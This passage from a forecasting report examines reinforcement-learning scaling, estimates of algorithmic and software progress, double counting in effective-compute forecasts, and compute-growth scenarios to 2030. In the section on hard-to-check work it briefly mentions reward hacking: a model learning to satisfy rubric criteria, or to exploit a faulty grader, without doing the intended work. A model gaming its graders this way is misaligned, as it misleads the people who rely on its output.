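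Other researchers found the opposite with longer training or harder tasks. The 2025 ProRL study trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours and, according to Khatri and colleagues, found solution strategies that the original model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which grading the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison.

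Cheng and colleagues' own results were mixed. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, maths training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a maths competition, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on another benchmark.

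They also compared how the models solved 240 questions. The trained model used 2.7 strategies per question, compared with the original model's 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

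For long tasks, the distinction between new and existing abilities matters less. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so even a test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly show no successes. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that earlier models couldn't do, however much computation they used when answering.

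Developers also reuse successful attempts as examples in later training, so the next model can start with strategies that were rare in the last one. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution about short problems and brief training, but it is a poor estimate of where frontier models will stop improving.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, doubts that reinforcement learning can scale far. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information a model can receive per token, measured in bits. One bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits that the model couldn't already predict, whereas a whole attempt in reinforcement learning provides at most one, for success or failure.

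If the eight attempts in the first example were each 10,000 tokens long, they would yield at most 8 bits, while pretraining on the same 80,000 tokens would yield about 240,000. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger. Attempts at tasks the model nearly always fails provide even less information, because the result is predictable. At a 2% success rate, an attempt provides only 0.14 bits on average. Beren Millidge adds in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that each token takes more chip time, since generating text uses chips much less efficiently than reading it.

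Ord acknowledges that these are only upper limits, and that graders can provide more information by giving partial credit. The value of the information matters too. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is trivial, such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment, while knowing whether a repair worked is nearly always useful. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of large gains came from training that supplied very few bits by Ord's measure, and the number of bits is a poor guide to capability.

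A large efficiency gap between reinforcement learning and pretraining at one point in training also doesn't establish that returns will fall faster. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every level of performance, the curve of performance against compute would move sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. Returns would fall faster only if the gap grew during training, which may happen as tasks get longer.

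In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates the slope directly from a chart OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times more computation to answer questions raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more computation. He finds the same pattern in comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5.

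In its reply, Epoch AI points out that the chart had few data points and no numbers on its compute axes. Better methods can also steepen the curve. The best method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's training efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. These are good reasons to doubt the factor of 10,000 and to treat o1 as a weak basis for estimating returns to reinforcement learning, but they don't show that those returns are high.

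### When reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining

Ord has a stronger argument about cost, which needs no assumption about bits. Reinforcement learning started from a tiny base, so developers could multiply it many times while hardly changing the total. In this table, pretraining compute is fixed at 1:

| Reinforcement learning before | After a tenfold increase | Total compute before | Total after | Growth in total |
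|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

Multiplying reinforcement learning by 100 over the first two steps only doubles the total, but multiplying it by 100 again over the next two makes the total about 50 times larger.

In 2025, typical reinforcement-learning stages used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest complete training runs used over 10²⁶, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Developers were increasing reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that it could catch up with total training compute within about a year, after which its growth would slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months.

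xAI may have reached this point first, since Ord notes that its launch chart for Grok 4 seemed to show equal amounts of the two kinds of training. Other developers had further to go. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. A developer starting at 5% could increase it 20-fold while less than doubling the total. By late 2026 the leaders have probably used up most of this cheap growth, but Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend.

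In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. The best ECI score has kept rising since, with no sign of a slowdown. This doesn't refute him, because better tasks and renewed pretraining may have produced part of the rise, but it suggests that forecasts shouldn't assume progress will stop suddenly when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. Beyond that point, more of the improvement will have to come from better tasks and methods, or from larger total budgets.

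### Work that is hard to check

Automatic checks have limits even in coding, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly designed. For work that is harder to check, developers usually use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score each attempt. An accountant might require a report to identify a missed deadline and explain the penalty. A rubric can provide feedback on almost any subject, but the model being trained may learn to satisfy the criteria without producing a report that an accountant would want.

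Training on checkable tasks might instead improve other skills indirectly, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and their scores on many tasks outside maths moved in opposite directions. Adding code to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and suppliers are now moving towards office work and longer projects.

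Ord predicts that new models will increasingly improve only in the areas their developers choose to train. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects at once, so a gain on one test usually came with gains elsewhere. Reinforcement learning has often produced specialists, such as a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but, according to Ord, couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. The comparison is imperfect because language models start with far broader knowledge.

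Models have improved at work that requires judgement. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time. That is impressive, but developers can train for the same kinds of tasks, and each task comes with clear instructions and supporting documents. Epoch AI's trial with its own work, which no model passed, is closer to an ordinary job.

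Feedback is slowest for projects such as running a business or choosing a research programme, where results take months to appear. A developer can simulate parts of these projects, but a simulation that takes little compute leaves out much of what makes the decisions difficult.

Reinforcement learning seems about 85% likely to still be producing clear gains on checkable tasks at the end of 2027, because developers can keep buying and building new tasks. There is perhaps a 50% chance that performance on hard-to-check tasks will improve even half as fast. Programs can score the answers on most of the benchmarks behind the ECI, so the index could stay on trend even if hard-to-check tasks improve more slowly than that.

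## Measuring software progress without counting gains twice

Better text, reinforcement-learning tasks and network designs all let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Outsiders can rarely separate their effects, so researchers usually measure the total and call it software progress. Their central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would be equivalent to having about ten times as much compute, and the highest to having more than three million times as much.

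### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

The simplest method starts with a level of performance, such as a benchmark score. The researcher lists the models that reached it, plots training compute against release date and draws a line through the points. If reaching the score took 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ the next, software progress was fourfold.

Comparing how much training compute different models needed to reach the same performance takes almost no theory, but there are usually only a handful of models to plot. Anson Ho gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies probably just chose final training runs of different sizes, since a fivefold software gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

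A comparison over several years gives a more believable answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, although both used the same amount of training compute. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models to convert this difference in scores into a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Fitting a formula to many models

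The alternative is to fit one formula that relates performance to both compute and time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extends the Chinchilla formula by assuming that each year multiplies the value of every parameter and every token by a constant. It fits this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting standard collections of text.

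Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so savings in the two multiply. If the parameters needed for a given error halved every 24 months and the tokens every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months. The estimated halving time for compute was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). This total was much more stable than the separate estimates for parameters and data, because small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters.

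*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces prediction error with the kind of capability score behind the ECI:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose. They found that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

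e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only three model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1) with four models in each. The estimate of annual progress would be fourfold using Llama 2 alone and about twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods would have to account for more of the overall rise in capability.

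Epoch AI's essay collects these estimates and two others from 2025. Aaron Scher produced one by tracking fixed scores, and Whitfill and colleagues produced the other by fitting a formula as part of their work on time horizons.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | Pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× (across model families) | Mostly pretraining |
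| The same study, ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Mostly pretraining |
| The same study, direct observation | 10× | 2–400× (range of estimates) | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Mostly pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | Mostly pretraining |
| Anson Ho, overall guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | All training |

The top row's interval is wider than the original paper's because it uses updated data. All the intervals overlap, so the studies hardly contradict each other. They support a gain of several-fold a year but don't show whether it is 3-fold or 20-fold.

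### Why the estimates disagree

Few models have both a published training compute and a score that researchers can compare over several years.

Developers also differ in skill, but the formulas usually assume that they all have the same methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this could bias estimates of software progress. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of the methods to data, and those estimates will be too low.

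The error can also go the other way. Whitfill notes an exponent on dataset size of about 0.04, while experiments that keep methods fixed give much higher values (0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit). His first-pass estimate is that using the low exponent overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The compute needed to reach a given model error would then halve about every six years, not every 8.4 months. Such slow progress is hard to reconcile with the gain from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, but the calculation shows how sensitive the method is to this exponent.

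Distillation makes progress look faster than it is when the compute figure leaves out the teacher model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore excludes distilled models, although developers don't always disclose which models are distilled.

Leaving out post-training, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, has the opposite effect. Later studies capture some of its benefits. Epoch AI's essay cites two figures for post-training alone. One is an informal estimate from Anthropic of threefold a year, given without reasoning, and the other is a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on some science and maths tests. Ho's overall guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training.

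Some similar figures measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines estimates of training efficiency with a measure of how cheaply models run, partly because the rates agree. A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement is a coincidence and that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. A forecast of frontier capability should treat training efficiency and running costs separately.

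### Methods that help more at larger scale

The formulas above also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods.

The researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range saved the most compute, a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67, and a better way of representing word order saved a factor of 1.44. Most other changes mattered much less.

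The compute savings from individual changes didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one should have saved 3.55-fold in total, but the measured saving was only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. When they included the switch to Transformers from an older design, the LSTM, the predicted saving was 21.7-fold and the measured saving was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed.

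An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Ten times more compute cut the reducible loss by about 19% for Transformers but only 14% for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

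This makes the Transformer a scale-dependent improvement. So is the switch from the 2020 scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla advice, because the cost of dividing compute badly between parameters and tokens rises in large runs. The study extends both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for 2023 compute levels:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of total, on a log scale |
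|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla division of compute | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the savings multiply. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues say the 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold gain. An earlier version of their own paper gave a total of more than 20,000-fold, extrapolated to larger runs.

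The extrapolation runs from the final experiments, which took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, an old type of chip, to the 2023 runs, which were more than 10,000 times larger than any of them. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% gives a total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. A harsher version of this check gives 17 to 2.16 million. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in both checks, so their share is better supported than the total.

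The share could even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) points out that the study gives mixture-of-experts a constant twofold saving, while other studies estimate that the saving grows with scale and put it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP or twentyfold at 10²⁰. Some methods may instead become less useful with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that data filtering helps small runs but becomes harmful when there is enough compute.

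Forethought also uses figures from the earlier version of the study to show how much compute growth contributed to the efficiency gain. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but the same discoveries would have raised it only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and the switch to Transformers would still have accounted for nearly all of the gain.

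### How much of the frontier's lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effect of compute from methods that all developers share and methods that only one company has. Their regression is

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

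The score is from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for guessing. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores are hard to move. On this scale 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. A tenfold increase in compute would therefore raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest of three periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, in line with the other estimates. But the whole gain appears between the earliest and middle periods. This may be noise, or it may result from leaving out reasoning models.

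Efficiency differed much more between companies. Microsoft got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek suggests that the company effect mostly reflects skill at making small models do well on exams rather than skill at advancing the frontier.

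Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. They compared the best models at either end of their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose by 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and company skill 0.3, while the remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3.

That large negative remainder could mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient or that its compute figure is too high. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used at most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would explain up to 87% of the rise with the same slope of 0.79, but only about half with the slope of 0.47 found among large models from major developers. These calculations are rough because correcting the compute figure would also change the fitted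 slopes. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such outside estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

Even with perfect data, a comparison of different models can't prove that compute caused the higher scores. Companies tend to give their largest runs their best data and most careful tuning. The regression adjusts for each company's average skill but not for the extra effort that goes into its flagship model, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the gains from that effort. A causal test would require training one recipe at several sizes, or several recipes at one size.

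The share attributed to training compute also depends on the period studied. By the study's figures, frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold in the sample while shared efficiency grew only 7.5-fold, so compute was bound to explain most of the difference. Models have improved since Grok 4 without any larger known training run, so a regression on that period alone might attribute very little to training compute.

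### How gains get counted twice

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three annual growth factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Multiplying them is legitimate because the first two factors cover physical compute and the third covers software.

Suppose a forecaster then reads that training data is getting 1.5 times better each year and multiplies that in as a fourth factor, which raises the total to 16.9. But the threefold software gain came from comparing whole models, so it already includes the gains from better data. The forecast is therefore 1.5 times too high after one year and 7.6 times too high after five. To show data separately, the forecaster has to split the software factor into 1.5 for data and 2 for everything else.

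Multiplying separate measurements can overstate the total even when they don't obviously overlap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. This resembles the test that Beren Millidge proposed for his claim that most algorithmic progress is really better data. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but changing both reduced compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

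Patel and Han still describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, a forecast of effective compute should use the joint figure. That figure is probably too low for frontier models, since the experiment left out post-training and synthetic data and couldn't capture gains that appear only in larger runs.

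Scale-dependent improvements can cause a subtler error, which is to mistake the effect of larger training runs for software progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models with no new methods. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year because the design's advantage increases with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

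A forecast built on modern models should use the Transformer as its baseline. The slope of capability against compute in the Llama families already includes the Transformer's better scaling, so multiplying by the 63% would count that gain twice. This problem affects the 2024 estimate most, because its data go back to 2012, and the 2025 estimates much less, because they mostly compare Transformers with one another.

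The table below gives each improvement one place in the forecast:

| Improvement | Where to count it | Where not to count it again |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, faster chips or a longer run | Training compute | Software progress |
| Higher utilization, fewer failures or lower-precision arithmetic | Training compute, as useful arithmetic per chip | Software progress |
| More text of the same quality | Training compute, because 6ND includes the tokens | A separate data factor |
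| Filtered, rewritten or synthetic text | Software progress | A separate data factor |
| Better network designs and optimizers | Software progress | Utilization |
| More reinforcement-learning attempts | Training compute | Software progress |
| Better reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Software progress | A separate reinforcement-learning factor |
| Larger gains from an existing method in larger runs | The slope of capability against compute | Software progress |
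| Distillation | Compute of teacher and student together | Software progress at the frontier |
| Longer reasoning when answering | Inference compute | Training compute or software progress |

Software that runs the same arithmetic faster belongs in the utilization row. FlashAttention, for example, shortens training by raising the compute a chip delivers per second, without changing the number of FLOP a model needs.

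Separate factors can still influence each other. A scenario with far fewer new chips should usually also have slower software progress, because researchers can run fewer experiments.

### An estimate for 2027

The recent ECI trend offers a rough check on these rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while the ECI fixes them at 130 and 150. With k at 0.168, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 ECI points. A rise of 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow about 33-fold. If training compute grew between 2.6-fold and fourfold, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 8 to 13.

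This estimate fits Ho's guess of tenfold but doesn't independently support it, because both rely on the same twelve Llama models. It also counts as software progress some gains that came from letting models reason for longer when answering. Part of the recent pace came from the introduction of reasoning models, a gain developers can't repeat.

A reasonable central estimate for 2027 is therefore sixfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 25, before any extra acceleration from AI systems doing the research. The low end is close to what the small pretraining experiments found. The high end would require post-training to keep improving as quickly as it has since 2024. The estimate includes gains from better data and reinforcement-learning tasks, but not from better use of chips.

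## Combining the inputs into a forecast

To turn growth in compute and software into a forecast of capability, we need to know how many ECI points a given gain in effective compute adds. The calculation below uses round numbers for illustration and is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions change the answer.

### A worked forecast

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If those two inputs produced the whole rise, each tenfold gain in effective compute was worth

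14 ÷ log₁₀(12) ≈ 13 points

Compute here means all the computing a developer does for training and research. It grew about fourfold in 2025 at the five US developers with the most chips. The size of the largest known training run wouldn't work as a measure because it hasn't changed since July 2025.

If compute growth slows to twofold a year but software progress continues as before, effective compute grows sixfold, and the forecast is 13 × log₁₀(6), or about 10 points a year.

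Software progress might slow too, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Suppose half of software progress depends on compute growth. Twofold growth is half of fourfold growth on a logarithmic scale, so that half of software progress also slows by half. Overall, software progress continues at three-quarters of its previous rate, falling from threefold to 3^0.75, or about 2.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about 4.6-fold, and the forecast is 8.5 points a year.

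With no compute growth at all, the same two assumptions give about 6 points and 3 points.

Threefold is near the low end of the estimates for software progress, so the table also includes results for tenfold. At that rate, effective compute grew 40-fold a year in the past, and each tenfold increase in it added only 8.7 points. The 1.4× row is roughly the growth in compute that cheaper chips would provide if spending stayed flat.

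| Compute growth per year | Software 3×, independent | Software 3×, half dependent | Software 10×, independent | Software 10×, half dependent | Either rate, fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2× | 10.1 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.4× | 8.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| None | 6.2 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 0 |

The rate of software progress affects the forecast less than whether that progress depends on compute. Raising the rate from threefold to tenfold never adds more than 2.5 points, because a higher rate also means that each past gain in effective compute was worth less. With twofold compute growth, going from independent to fully dependent software progress lowers the forecast by three to four points a year. With no compute growth, full dependence stops progress altogether.

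A forecaster who takes the value of a tenfold gain from another source loses this protection. The Llama models gave about 9 points per tenfold gain. At that value, effective compute growth of 12-fold a year produces fewer than 10 points a year, well below the actual gain, while 40-fold growth produces 14.4. So the Llama figure fits the recent trend only if software progress has been close to tenfold a year.

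The forecast also depends on the choice of trend. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the 12-fold growth produced 6 points instead of 14, every number in the table would be 57% lower. Six points is too pessimistic for a central case, because reasoning models have kept up the faster pace since September 2024. But the difference shows how much the forecast relies on reinforcement learning continuing to improve models.

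### When inputs multiply and when the scarcest one governs

Suppose two inputs start in balance, then one doubles every year for five years while the other stays fixed. If output is the product of the two, it rises 32-fold. If the scarcer input limits output, as memory does in chip production, output doesn't rise.

Effective compute follows the multiplying rule, which is often reasonable because compute can replace some missing data. A developer who is short of text can use more chips to generate thousands of attempts at a problem and keep those that pass a check.

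Better data also makes larger models more worthwhile. If better data made each token as useful as ten of the original tokens, models trained on 20 trillion tokens would improve more the larger they were. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss would fall by 16% for a model with 100 billion parameters, 27% for one with a trillion and 38% for one with 10 trillion, because limited data causes a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models.

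The scarcest input limits progress when no other input can replace it in time. A developer waiting for a grid connection can't use the chips in its warehouse. More compute doesn't help much with a faulty grader, because the model gets better at exploiting the fault. These limits usually loosen over the years. A chip designer can't change the memory in the chips it is selling now, but it can design the next chip with less memory.

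*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) relies on multiplying inputs, but says in a footnote that this method works only for modest changes. Because the inputs to training complement each other, we can't extrapolate far from gains in only one of them. The "no compute growth" row of the table is therefore more reliable as a one-year forecast than as a ten-year one.

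### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that growth in AI inputs will continue unless something specific prevents it, because simple trend lines have forecast those inputs well over the past decade. The report examines investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling obstacle before 2030.

The argument also includes a feedback loop in which more compute produces better models, which earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Epoch AI observed that the revenue of leading developers was tripling each year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify training clusters costing over $100 billion. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* adds that such a cluster could support a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken the largest AI cluster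 of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

Epoch AI treats compute as the limiting input. It argues that the most important algorithms are general methods for using more compute, and that researchers need compute to find them. It calls this "a key uncertainty", since capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute isn't the bottleneck. But if software progress does depend on compute, the forecast is more vulnerable to a chip shortage, which would slow software progress as well as the growth of compute.

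Epoch AI also considers whether companies will move their chips from training to serving customers. It expects both uses to grow together, because better models can do more valuable work. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 support this, since its spending on serving customers and on research both rose sharply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts and is more cautious. It finds that exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data is technically feasible until about 2030, and that fivefold annual growth would give the largest models about 3,000 times today's training compute. *AI in 2030* projects 1,000 times. A small difference in annual growth can account for this gap, since five years of fourfold growth gives about a 1,000-fold increase and five years of fivefold growth gives about 3,100-fold.

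Feasible doesn't mean likely, and the safety report includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that cover almost every possible outcome:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some hours-long tasks quickly, but need a lot of human support | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
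| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't assign probabilities. They also report a forecasting study in which experts gave a 50% chance that a model would score 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. This suggests that forecasts of individual tests can be too cautious, though mathematics is also where reinforcement learning works best.

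MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute by threefold annual progress in algorithms, and estimate that effective compute grows "over 10×" a year. They add a further threefold gain from post-training, which raises the total to more than 30-fold. This isn't obviously double counting, because their estimate for algorithms covers only pretraining. But the post-training figure is an informal guess by Anthropic.

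By one estimate, GPT-4 had up to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, before post-training. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, another million-fold increase would take just over four years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, don't expect the current pace to last. They think training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, and that algorithms will improve about 1,000-fold over the same decade. Together, these would increase effective compute ten-million-fold, or about fivefold a year on average. At that rate, a million-fold gain takes between eight and nine years. Using fivefold growth in effective compute would lower the worked forecast with threefold software progress from 14 ECI points a year to about 9. So even this case for rapid progress includes a substantial slowdown, unless AI systems begin to speed up the research.

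### A model of what happens when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues derive the fully dependent column of the table from two equations. The first is

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second describes how quickly methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. The equation has no term for researchers, and Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out runaway progress from software alone.

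The derivation has three steps, with every growth rate measured on a logarithmic scale. It starts from the fact that the horizon grows in proportion to growth in effective compute:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

In the Llama and Qwen families, γ was about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same methods lengthened the horizon by about 37%.

The next step finds how fast A can grow over the long run. Dividing the second equation by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so

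growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, they assume that final runs and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate, and

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, everything before the last term must also be constant. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth, and stopping compute growth eventually stops progress.

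The forecast combines OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, with the assumption that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these inputs, compute growth stays near its past pace until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, models complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They reach an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

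A slowdown delays harder milestones for longer because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose growth continues at its current rate for two years and then the rate halves. A milestone that was two years away arrives on time, one that was four years away takes six years, and one that was six years away takes ten.

Leaving researchers out of the model doesn't change its results much. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold a year to zero but hiring continued, horizons would keep growing at about a seventh of their old rate, equivalent to roughly 2 ECI points a year.

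Their forecast is more sensitive to the shape of F. The slight bend in the Llama and Qwen results may mean that each doubling of compute helps a little less than the last. When the researchers allow for this, a slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The main forecast could therefore be too optimistic, though the seven-year figure rests on very little data.

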